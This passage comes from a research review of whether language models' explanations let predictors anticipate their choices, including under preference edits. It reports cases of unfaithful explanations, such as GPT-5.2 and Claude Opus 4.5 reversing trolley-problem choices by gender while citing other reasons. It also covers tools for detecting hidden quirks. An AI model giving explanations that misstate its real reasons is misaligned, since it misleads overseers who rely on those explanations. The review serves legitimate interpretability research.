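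Before comparing models, Chen and colleagues checked that their measure could detect explanations they knew to be bad. They took questions the model had answered correctly and made it justify the opposite answer. Simulation precision, the share of implied answers that turn out right, fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the forced explanations pointed readers to the wrong answer more often than not. This difference is large but easy to detect. A harder check would compare the model's real reason with a different, equally good reason for the same answer.

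GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's on both tasks. The table gives the percentages for reasoning the model wrote before answering and for explanations it wrote afterwards.

| Task | GPT-3.5, before | GPT-3.5, after | GPT-4, before | GPT-4, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Human preference | 86.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

The order made little difference, although Chen and colleagues had expected reasoning written before the answer to reveal more.

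To see how much better an explanation could be, they asked people to answer StrategyQA questions, explain their answers and then answer the follow-up questions. The human explanations had a precision of 91.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4's on the same examples. The difference suggests that GPT-4 could have explained itself better. But part of the difference may arise because the predictor fills gaps in an explanation with ordinary human knowledge, and a person's next answer is more likely than a model's to rest on that knowledge.

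Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between an explanation's precision and how plausible people rated it. For each question, they compared four explanations, two from each model. Precision and plausibility correlated at 0.012, while different people's plausibility ratings correlated with one another at 0.388. They conclude that training models on human approval may not make the models' explanations any more predictive. The true correlation could be somewhat higher, because each precision score rested on only about six usable questions, and the resulting noise pulls the correlation towards zero. The result is still one of the best arguments for the prediction test, since readers grading explanations by eye would have missed what the test measures.

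GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the preference task than on StrategyQA. They picked the response that people preferred 66.7% of the time, and they answered 75.9% of StrategyQA questions correctly. But their explanations were more precise on the preference task, averaging 89.0% compared with 79.8% on StrategyQA. A model's choices can therefore be predictable without being right, and one would hope this also holds for a model trained to like cramped flats.

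However, Chen and colleagues did not measure how well the predictors would have done without the explanations, which is a serious gap. On the preference task, the predictor was GPT-4 and half of the choices it was predicting were GPT-4's own, so it might have scored well just by picking the response it would have chosen itself. Both models tested are also several generations old.

### Results with newer models

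Mayne and colleagues supplied the missing baseline and tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, all current in January 2026. Six of the seven datasets describe people by a fixed list of attributes. The model had to use these to judge, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave or whether someone earned more than $50,000 in 1994. The seventh, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars with failed brakes.

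Earlier researchers often made new questions by inserting random words or by changing one attribute at a time, which can produce a patient whose age and menopausal status don't fit together. For the six datasets about people, Mayne and colleagues instead looked for a second real record that differed from the first in at most two attributes. They drew 1,000 pairs from each of the seven datasets and had five language models predict each answer with and without the explanation.

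Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the normalised gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, so the best explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. The table shows ten of the models. Its last column gives the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five predictors wrong |
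|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 0.11 | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 0.36 | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 0.18 | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 0.35 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 0.33 | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 0.35 | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 0.27 | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 0.28 | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 0.31 | 5.8% |
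| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 0.28 | 7.8% |

Very small models explained themselves poorly, but above a modest size, larger or stronger models did not clearly do better. The highest gain, 0.37, came from Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Letting a model reason longer before it answered also made little difference. Rewording the instructions had a small effect on the one model tested, whose gain stayed between 0.26 and 0.30.

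A model's stated confidence gave some indication of how useful its explanation would be. Explanations raised accuracy by 11.9 points when stated confidence was high and by 4.5 points when it was low. Correctness does not explain this difference, because high-confidence answers were correct only 57% of the time, compared with 68% for the rare low-confidence answers.

Hong and Roth's study, which used StrategyQA, suggests that explanations can help people predict a model's answers by stating a criterion they can apply to the next question. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant used it to work out what the model would answer about guaranteed school lunches. When the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered, participants had to guess. Overall, the 28 participants improved by only two percentage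 points, far less than the language models that did the same task.

### Explanations written by another model

Any sensible commentary on the first answer might help a predictor, even if a different model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each family and excluded predictors related to the model that wrote the explanation.

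The model's own explanations did better than another family's in all five families, but by small margins. For GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 0.359 with their own explanations and 0.317 with another family's. The difference was smallest for Gemma 3, where the gains were 0.350 and 0.332. Across the five families, another family's explanations produced between 88% and 95% of the gain from the model's own.

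A pair of employee records shows where the remainder comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in an entry-level sales job would soon leave. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time at the company, while Sonnet cited low pay and a junior post for someone of her age and education. The second record described a woman with more education and a longer tenure. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's second answer after reading that model's explanation, but got it wrong after reading the other model's.

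Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can draw on information about itself that an outsider lacks. They also offer a simpler possibility, that models learned some facts about their own habits during training. Either way, most of the improvement on these datasets came from reasons that a different model could have supplied. This is a problem for reading a gain of 0.35 as a measure of how well a model knows itself, though not if the aim is only to predict.

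### Explanations that misled every predictor

Explanations improved predictions on average, but some made them worse. In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. The label is a little too strong for some of them, because the count includes items that the predictors would have got wrong anyway and items on which the model answered inconsistently.

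The most striking case is a version of the trolley problem. A self-driving car can continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside it, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that swerving would create a new danger for people outside the car and that keeping to the current course is generally better. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill four women and swerving would kill four men, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

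Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation about not actively harming people, and it reversed its choice in the same way. Neither explanation mentioned gender, yet the women survived in all four choices. A reader told only that these models would spare the women would have predicted all four. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could have played a part, though that is less likely when two models from different companies make the same switch.

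The wider results don't fit well with one possible reading of this, that models hide their biases. Mayne and colleagues checked which attributes had changed when an explanation misled every predictor. In the income data, changes in race, sex or age didn't raise the risk of this happening, but changes in education or occupation did. In the breast cancer data, the risk was 1.8 times as high when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. The models seem mostly to have had trouble describing how they used ordinary, relevant facts. For an edited preference, this is more worrying than hidden bias, because the edited attribute will usually be a fact of this kind.

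### Attributions compared with reasons in prose

Researchers can use prediction as a standard for comparing quite different kinds of explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares what models write about their own answers with *feature attributions*, which measure how much each part of the input influenced an answer. A program obtains these attributions by altering parts of the input and recording how the probability of the answer changes, so the model being explained doesn't have to describe anything.

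The experiment used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages and three models with seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. GPT-5 mini read each model's answer to one question in a pair and predicted its answer to the other, which was about the same passage. The researchers put the attributions into words by inserting the most influential sentence or word into a fixed template, similar to "the model mainly relies on ...". They also had a language model rewrite the same evidence as fluent prose.

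| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, in a template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and word, in a template | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

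The model's step-by-step reasoning did best, but a mechanically selected sentence beat the explanation that the model wrote after answering, so the result doesn't favour prose or attributions as such. The choice of sentence also mattered. For the Llama model, the most influential sentence gave a gain of 16.9 points, compared with 4.5 for a random sentence from the passage.

These gains may not measure insight into the model. The paper's printed predictor prompts contain both questions and the first answer, but not the passage, so a quoted sentence could help by giving the predictor some of the text it needed. One of the paper's examples comes close to leakage, because the model's reasoning included the observation that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the question to be predicted was when that office was founded. With a different predictor, DeepSeek-R1, the gain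 from the most influential sentence fell to 3.9 points for the Llama model, while the gain from step-by-step reasoning held up at 17.9.

A second experiment in the same paper suggests how much the missing text mattered. The researchers trained a smaller model to imitate each of the larger ones, with or without explanations in its training data, and then gave it the passage during testing. Training on the influential sentences now made almost no difference for any of the three models. Training on step-by-step reasoning still raised the score by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. Learning from explanations differs from reading them, so the two experiments aren't strictly comparable, but the advantage of step-by-step reasoning looks more robust than that of the influential sentences.

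As in Mayne and colleagues' experiment, most of the benefit came from information about the task and a smaller part from information about the particular model. When the predictor read one model's reasoning and forecast another model's answers, the gain was still between 16.3 and 22.8 points. Each model's answers were easiest to predict from its own reasoning, by 0.4 to 5.0 points.

Other studies rank the formats differently. Hong and Roth, like Chen and colleagues, found no advantage for reasoning written before the answer. With their weaker predictor model, such reasoning raised accuracy by 30.2 points, compared with 31.5 for explanations written afterwards. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen models gave to users did better than the same models' private reasoning. The explanations were also shorter, averaging 135 words against 722, and the models had been told to discuss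 what influenced the decision. No format did best in every study, so a researcher testing an edited model may benefit from trying several.

### What carries over to edited preferences

These experiments show that a model's explanations often help others predict its ordinary judgements, most of which concern facts, but none of the experiments changed a model's preferences. The same procedure can easily be used to test edited preferences, and it would still need a baseline, but the explanations would probably improve prediction by a different amount.

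Without any explanation, the predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study were right 64% to 75% of the time, partly because they judged patients and employees much as the tested models did. They would lose this advantage where an unusual edit has changed the model's choices. An accurate explanation could then produce a gain well above 0.37, while one that gave the conventional reasons could easily make the gain negative.

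Explanations written by other models should also predict choices less well after an edit. An outside model can guess why someone might call an employee likely to leave, but if asked to justify choosing a one-room flat, it would probably suggest the rent before suggesting that extra space is a drawback. The small advantage that models had when explaining themselves could therefore grow, provided that they can report what the edit changed.

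The least encouraging evidence comes from Moral Machines, the dataset closest to a test of preferences, in which the model chooses who should die and no answer is correct. The normalised gain there averaged only 0.06, compared with 0.43 for diabetes. Explanations from every Gemma 3 model and from the two smallest Qwen models made the predictions worse, and Gemma 3 12B scored −0.30. Two models also scored only 0.09 and 0.03 on questions about social stereotypes. Mayne and colleagues warn against reading much into differences between datasets, and they built the Moral Machines pairs differently, by changing how many people of each kind were in danger. But if explanations of value-laden choices are less informative, results from medical records will overstate how well a model can explain an edited preference.

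Training can also change the quality of a model's explanations independently of its choices. Mayne and colleagues tested the Olmo 3 family of models, whose developers released copies from successive stages of training. The normalised gain generally rose during the later stages, when the models learned to act as assistants and to reason, and reached 0.34 for the largest reasoning model. But it fell after the researchers' copies went through one more round of training on instructions. A preference edit made by fine-tuning is also a further round of training, so a low score afterwards could mean either that the model can't describe its new preference or that the training made all its explanations worse. Testing the edited model's explanations of choices that the edit didn't change would help distinguish these possibilities.

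## The view that good prediction proves too little

A high prediction score can be as hard to interpret as a low one. Suppose a reader learns from a model's explanation that it likes small, quiet flats, and then correctly predicts nine of its next ten choices. Sceptics accept that the explanation may have been useful but doubt that it shows how the model chose. The reader might have guessed the choices anyway, the explanation might have revealed them directly, or the model might have inferred a likely reason for its behaviour as an outsider would.

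### Guessing without the explanation

Hase and colleagues argue that a correct prediction doesn't count in an explanation's favor if the predictor could have made it from the question alone. For one of the systems they tested, the explanations tended to reveal the answer on the questions where it was already easy to guess.

The model's earlier answer also helps a predictor guess. Subtracting a baseline removes the effect of such guesses only if the predictor guesses equally well with and without the explanation, and an explanation can change how a predictor uses the information it already has. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, for example, explanations made predictors less likely to expect the model to change its answer when it didn't. Any text that made the first answer look firm might have had some of that effect, whether or not it contained the model's real criteria.

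A preference edit weakens the part of this argument about common sense, because common sense points to the wrong flat on changed items. It does not weaken the part about earlier answers, because a single choice by the edited model can reveal that it now prefers smaller flats.

### Explanations that give away the answer

To measure leakage, Hase and colleagues used human-written explanations to train small language models to answer questions and explain their answers. They did not edit any preferences. The table shows the results for multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The last column gives the leakage-adjusted score, which gives equal weight to leaking and non-leaking explanations.

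| Source of the explanation | Correct predictions with the explanation | Leakage-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| A model, after choosing its answer | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| People, explaining the correct answer | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| A model, for each possible answer, before a second model chose one | 88.5% | 10.3 |
| A model, from the question alone, before a second model answered | 82.2% | 3.8 |
| A model, from the question alone, separately from its own answer | 81.1% | −7.1 |

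The model that explained itself after choosing had the highest accuracy, but after the adjustment its explanations had no measurable benefit. About 86% of them leaked the answer. The human explanations leaked about as often, by the predictor's estimate, but helped a great deal. So leaking is not a fault in itself, as Hase and colleagues point out. A good explanation will often make the answer obvious, and the test has to measure whether it contains anything else.

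People are not good at making this distinction. When crowdworkers rated explanations from one to five, they gave slightly higher ratings to those that leaked (2.58 against 2.44 on the everyday questions). Their ratings also had little to do with how much an explanation helped the predictor. Hase and colleagues also tried training models to write explanations that helped the predictor without leaking. For one model, the share of explanations that leaked fell from 86% to 75%, but its adjusted score did not clearly improve.

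Held-out items prevent the simplest leaks, but if a model has been edited to prefer smaller flats, for example, the statement "I always take the smaller flat" is enough to predict its choice in nearly every new pair. A sceptic could call this statement a summary of the model's choices rather than a reason for them. A developer who only wants to know what the model will choose can ignore the distinction, but it matters to anyone who treats the score as evidence of how the model chooses.

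### Guessing as an outsider would

A model could also describe itself correctly without drawing on any information about its own workings. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) raised this possibility about people in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They argued that people usually explain their own behaviour by judging which causes would be plausible, using theories they share with the people around them, rather than by recalling the process behind it.

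In one of their studies, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

People can be wrong about themselves and still have some access to their own reasons, so Nisbett and Wilson put more weight on a comparison with outsiders. They describe an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows in which women read a long application for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged the applicant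 on four qualities and reported how much each fact had influenced them. The researchers measured each fact's true effect by comparing readers who had and hadn't been given it. A separate group, who never saw the application, read one-line descriptions of the five facts and estimated how each would affect their judgement.

| Judgement | Correlation between readers' reports and observers' estimates | Correlation between readers' reports and true effects |
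|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers described their judgements of intelligence very accurately, so anyone relying on their reports would have predicted the judgements well. But the observers' estimates were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even a highly accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has heard the situation described.

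This evidence is limited because each correlation compares only five averages, and averaging over many readers hides what is particular to one person's report. Nisbett and Wilson also chose many of their situations because they expected people to misreport what influenced them, and they say their studies don't prove that people could never report such influences accurately.

Language models learn from a lot of human writing, so they can make the same kind of guess. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, give the example of a model that rejects a job applicant and then edits the CV so that it would accept the applicant. If the model accepts the edited CV in a new conversation, the edit changed something that matters to its decision. But Madsen and colleagues note that a model could pass such tests without being able to model itself,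 if it imitates how people decide and explain well enough. To pass this one, it would only need to know what recruiters usually look for.

### An explanation from an unedited model

Nisbett and Wilson's rule suggests a control for edited preferences. Researchers keep a copy of the model from before the edit, show it a pair of flats and the edited model's choice, and ask why another model might have chosen that way. A predictor then uses the copy's explanation to forecast the edited model's choices on held-out items. The copy has the same general knowledge and writing style as the edited model, but not the edited preference. Researchers have to tell it the choice because otherwise it would probably pick the larger flat and explain that choice instead.

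Suppose predictors are right 60% of the time without an explanation, 72% with the copy's explanation and 76% with the edited model's own. The edited model's explanation raises accuracy by 16 points, but the copy's explanation, which is an outsider's guess, raises it by 12, so only the other four points could be a sign of privileged access.

The comparison is fair only if both models have the same evidence. If the edited model has made twenty choices earlier in the conversation, the copy's prompt should include all twenty. Matching what the edited model learned during the edit is harder, because the edit may have used thousands of choices. A stricter control is to train a different model on the same choices and ask it to predict or explain the edited model's behaviour.

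Existing experiments come close to this control but don't quite supply it. Plunkett and colleagues compared ratings before and after the edit, which rules out common sense, but the unedited models hadn't seen any of the edited models' choices, and an outsider who had seen them might have done better. Mayne and colleagues substituted explanations from other models that had given the same answer, and these produced most of the gain, but their study didn't use edited preferences.

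If the edited model and its copy predicted the choices equally well, the prediction score would give no reason to credit the edited model with self-knowledge. It would not prove that the edited model was guessing, because two people can give the same correct answer when one remembers it and the other works it out. Researchers would have to look for evidence of self-knowledge in the edited model's internal activity.

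### Surprising behaviour in real conversations

Shared theories about why people do things should be least useful when a model does something odd. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues published a test built from such cases. Their method, Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits (CHIVE), edits prompts, and the main tests use ordinary models without edited preferences.

The researchers took 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and had each model answer every prompt 30 times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read the answers and picked out unexpected behaviour that occurred in at least 30% of them. It proposed possible causes and tested each one by changing the prompt, collecting 30 new answers and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred. It typically ran 10 to 15 experiments for each behaviour. A judging step scored how well the experiments supported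 the proposed cause, and the researchers kept only the high-scoring cases.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was given a short piece of code that generates random numbers from two inputs named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 answers, it described the range of possible results as 2 to 9 when it was really 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 answers. Removing the rest of the program made almost no difference. The names caused the mistake, even though the arithmetic was visible in the code.

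Another case is closer to a preference. A user asked Qwen3-8B to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers and mentioned in its written reasoning that the show had been a big hit. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only four of 30. Like the passers-by with the stockings, the model gave a sensible reason for a choice that depended mostly on position.

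The researchers wrote up to four claims from each investigation, up to two true and up to two false. Each claim had the form "this change to the prompt would make the behaviour much more or less common". The false ones were hard to dismiss because the investigator had thought them plausible enough to test. The researchers removed claims with vague causes, unclear changes or results they couldn't reproduce, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

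### Predictions from the transcript and from three tools

The baseline predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. The researchers then let it use one of three tools for reading Gemma's internal activity. An *activation oracle* is a model that answers questions about that activity, a *natural-language autoencoder* describes it in prose, and a *sparse autoencoder* breaks it into features with short labels. The researchers repeated the test with predictors from OpenAI and Google. The table gives each predictor's AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5.

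| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, including when it reasoned before answering, and for the full set of 4,433 claims about Gemma.

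The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature the researchers changed and the behaviour, but they hardly ever connected the two. A judge found that the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only three of 479 true claims. The descriptions did affect the predictions, mostly by making Opus more likely to predict that a change would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

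These outputs are not the model's own explanations, so the result bears only indirectly on the prediction test. It does show how much a capable reader can infer from a transcript alone, and how hard it is to add useful information beyond that. Such outputs may be more useful for edited preferences. Karvonen and colleagues note that the same kinds of tools have helped investigators find hidden quirks in fine-tuned models, because narrow fine-tuning leaves unusual content in a model's activity that doesn't appear in the prompt. A preference edit made by fine-tuning could leave similar traces.

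### The models' own explanations

Karvonen and colleagues also asked two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, to explain their behavior. Five predictors, ranging from the fairly small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, judged the claims from the transcript, with and without these explanations. Neither model's explanations improved the predictors' judgments.

The researchers then trained both models on the reports from tens of thousands of investigations, which listed the causes of each behaviour, the experiments that supported them and the hypotheses that had failed. The models' explanations then helped the weakest predictors but misled the strongest. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the harm to explanations that were confident and specific but often wrong. A mediocre explanation can still improve on a weak predictor's own guess, but it may lead a strong predictor to abandon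 a better one.

The same explanations had a positive simulatability gain with some readers and a negative gain with others, which is a serious problem for treating the gain as a property of the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues add that the measure may understate what the models learned. Weak predictors may fail to use a correct explanation, and strong ones already predict so well that an explanation has to be very good to help them.

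Another test used planted hints, such as a user's opinion about who was at fault in a dispute. The researchers asked each model to explain its answer and checked whether it cited the hint only when the hint had affected the answer. Training raised the larger model's accuracy from 59% to 68% but did not help the smaller one. Opus scored 64% from reading the larger model's transcripts. In the disputes, Opus cited the user's opinion every time, which was plausible but no more accurate than chance. The trained model cited the opinion in 61% of the cases where it had affected the answer and 31% of those where it hadn't. The trained model therefore did better than Opus on the disputes, but Opus had no training on the model's behaviour, so the comparison isn't evidence of privileged access.

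Training the models to judge yes-or-no claims about themselves worked better. Both improved substantially on new claims and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus, which had only read the transcripts. On the unfiltered claims, they beat Opus by 0.015 and 0.033. The improvement also carried over to planted hints, which the training had not targeted. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said in the disputes that removing the user's opinion would change its answer. After training, it said so in 82% of the cases where this was true and 9% of those where it was false.

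Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this skill depended on privileged access by training Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen's behaviour. They did the same with claims about Llama. A model that could use privileged access should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, but neither had this advantage.

The result comes from yes-or-no predictions, so it doesn't directly test explanations in prose. It also conflicts with work by Li and colleagues, who found an advantage for the same pair of models on planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why. The effect may be fragile, or both models may have needed more training to learn the general pattern of the behaviour before inside information could make a difference.

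### Replies and differences in design

Supporters of the prediction test can reply that the baseline already accounts for much of this, because common sense cannot produce a gain if the predictor uses it equally well with and without the explanation. This is a good reply to the argument about prior knowledge but a poor one to the argument about outsiders, because a guess by the model can contain information that the predictor hadn't thought of.

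They can also object to the choice of cases. Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviour because it was unexpected, which tends to exclude cases where the obvious reason is the right one. A model could explain most of its ordinary behaviour correctly and still do badly on the selected cases, so the results don't show how often explanations help across all conversations. A sceptic might answer that nobody needs an explanation when the obvious reason is correct, and that a preference edit is often unusual by design.

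Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from all 18 of their models improved predictions. One of those models was Qwen3-8B, whose untrained explanations gave no benefit in CHIVE, so the choice of model can't fully account for the conflict between the two studies. The table compares their study with the CHIVE test of untrained explanations.

| | Explanations helped | Explanations did not help |
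|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Ordinary judgements | Behaviour selected for being unexpected |
| Material | Mostly short records with a fixed list of attributes | Mostly real conversations, often long |
| What the predictor sees without the explanation | One question and the model's answer | The whole transcript and the frequency of the behaviour |
| What the predictor forecasts | The answer to a similar question | Whether a change to the prompt would shift that frequency by at least 30 points |
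| Reasoning before the answer | Yes, except in Gemma models | No |
| Most capable predictor | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |

The strength of the predictors probably explains part of the difference, since the stronger predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study gained less from explanations. It can't explain all of it, because untrained explanations in CHIVE did not help the weak predictors either.

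Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference came from the material. When a record has only ten attributes, an explanation that mentions the two or three most important ones will be relevant to many of the possible changes. A long conversation contains far more possible causes, and an explanation that misses the one under test does not help the predictor. The transcript also includes the model's full response, which may already contain the reasons an explanation would give.

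The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. Edited preferences could help separate two of these differences. A pair of flats is a short list of attributes, like the records that models explained fairly well, but a model that has learned to dislike spacious flats makes choices as unexpected as those in CHIVE. If its explanations still helped predictors, the trouble in CHIVE would seem to come more from long, messy conversations than from surprising behaviour.

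## How the choice of held-out items changes the result

The choice of test items can decide whether an edited model's explanation passes or fails. Suppose an edit changes 60 of a model's 200 choices between flats. When the developer asks for its reasons, the model still describes its old preference for plenty of space. A reader who applies this description perfectly will predict the model's old choices. These predictions are right for the 140 choices the edit left alone and wrong for the 60 it changed, so the reader scores 70% even though the explanation contains nothing about the edit.

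### Changed and unchanged items

The 70% is the share of choices that stayed the same. The same explanation would have scored 90% if the edit had changed 20 of the 200 choices, and 40% if it had changed 120. The table compares this explanation with two others, using invented figures.

| What the explanation conveys | 60 changed items | 140 unchanged items | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old preferences | 0% | 100% | 70% |
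| "The opposite of before" | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| The new preferences, roughly | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Over all 200 items, the rough account of the new preferences beats the old ones by only five points. Testing only the changed items would give the old preferences a score of zero, but it would also give a perfect score to "the opposite of before", which doesn't mention size or quiet. Researchers therefore need to score changed and unchanged items separately. They can also average the two scores with equal weight to get a single figure, which is 50% for the old preferences, 50% for "the opposite of before" and 75% for the rough account.

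The predictor also shouldn't know which group an item belongs to. With only two options, anyone who knows the old choice and that the edit changed it can work out the new one, so researchers should mix the groups and leave them unlabelled.

Some items will look changed only because the model is inconsistent. If the unedited model gives a different answer to 5% of items when researchers ask twice, about 10 of the 200 will seem to have changed without any edit. Asking both versions about each item several times makes the real changes easier to find.

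### Items written from the explanation

In Chen and colleagues' study, language models wrote questions based on the explanation, which implied an answer to only 59% of the factual questions and 79% of those about preferred responses. The researchers also tried a program that ignored the explanation and made small changes to the original question. The explanation implied an answer to 56% of the program's questions, but these were much more alike. They scored 34 out of 100 on a diversity measure based on shared words, compared with 66 for the questions the language models wrote.

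The weakness of this method is that the questions cover only what the explanation mentions. Suppose the edited model gives a preference for plenty of light as its explanation, which is true but unrelated to the edit. The new items will then be about light, and the explanation will pass without anyone checking how size now affects the model's choices. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which questions the models happened to write, and suggest that users and developers decide which kinds of question matter to them.

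A vague explanation can also have high precision while predicting few choices. For example, one explanation might imply an answer for only 10 of 200 pairs of flats, all correct, while another implies an answer for 180, of which 153 are correct. The first has a precision of 100% and the second 85%, but if the predictor guessed the remaining items by tossing a coin, the first would lead to about 105 correct predictions and the second to about 163. Measuring generality, the variety of items an explanation covers, doesn't fully solve this, because an explanation that covers only ten very different items can still score well. Researchers also can't infer one measure from the other, since Chen and colleagues found correlations between generality and precision of only −0.01 to 0.05.

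Vagueness is harder to handle when the model answers in free text. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) counts a prediction as correct if the model's output falls within the range of outputs the reader expected. A vague explanation leaves that range wide and the prediction easy to get right, so the method counts an item only if the explanation narrows the range considerably. For choices between two flats, it is simpler to test every explanation on the same items and require a guess on each.

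### Items at a set distance

Researchers can also choose items without looking at the explanation, as Mayne and colleagues did with their pairs of similar real records. They skipped any record with fewer than ten close neighbours, so unusual people were less likely to appear in the test. Real listings also have a drawback for testing preference edits, because small flats tend to be cheap. If a model was edited to choose by size, a predictor could do well by assuming it chooses by price.

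The result also depends on how similar the new item is to the explained one. If they are nearly the same, the predictor can repeat the model's first answer and usually be right. Hong and Roth found that many participants did this when the new question was almost a paraphrase of the old one, so the explanation could do little to improve their predictions.

If the held-out items are too different from the ones the model explained, the test starts to measure the model's factual knowledge. Mayne and colleagues give an example from Chen and colleagues' work, in which a model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The reader can tell that the model will compare weights, but not what weight it will give for a dollar bill, so the reader could predict the wrong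 answer even if the model applies its stated reasoning perfectly.

Chen and colleagues had the same difficulty with an explanation that compared the lifespans of monkeys and people. Some annotators thought it implied an answer about whether turtles outlive sharks, because the same method applies. Others thought it didn't, because it gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks.

When Mayne and colleagues allowed records to differ in up to one, three or five attributes, the normalised gain for the one model they tested fell as the limit rose. So two studies can report different gains for the same model just because one used items that differed in more attributes. For flats, researchers can remove much of the world-knowledge problem by stating each attribute outright, for example by writing "noise level 8 out of 10" instead of "above a bar", which requires a guess about how noisy the model thinks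 bars are.

### Unbalanced answers

A predictor can also score well by always guessing the model's most common answer. Mayne and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing neighbouring records with a mix of correct answers. This doesn't guarantee that the model's own answers will vary, and their smallest model still gave the same answer almost every time.

Preference questions have no correct answers, so researchers would have to balance the test set by the edited model's choices instead. If the model picks the smaller flat in 90% of the test pairs, a reader who knows only that it likes small flats will be right 90% of the time by always predicting the smaller one. The test needs more pairs in which the model picks the larger flat because it is quieter.

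Researchers should also check how often the model gives the same answer to the new question as to the one it explained. If it usually does, explanations will score better for correcting predictors' tendency to expect its answer to change too often, even if they reveal little about the model's reasons.

### Items that differ in one attribute

Changing one attribute at a time shows clearly whether that attribute matters. It can also produce implausible records, such as an executive earning less than $3,000 a month in Mayne and colleagues' employee data. This is less of a problem for invented flats, where unusual combinations help to separate attributes that normally go together.

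For preferences, the bigger problem is that such items are too easy. If two flats differ only in size, a reader who knows that the model likes small flats can predict the choice without knowing how much size matters. With the earlier weights of −40 for size and +80 for quiet, a flat that is 0.5 smaller than the other gains 20 points. If it is also 0.2 less quiet, it loses 16 points and the model still picks it, but if it is 0.3 less quiet, it loses 24 and the model picks the other flat. The explanation "I like small, quiet flats" is true in both cases but doesn't let the reader predict which flat the model will pick.

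### Seven kinds of question compared

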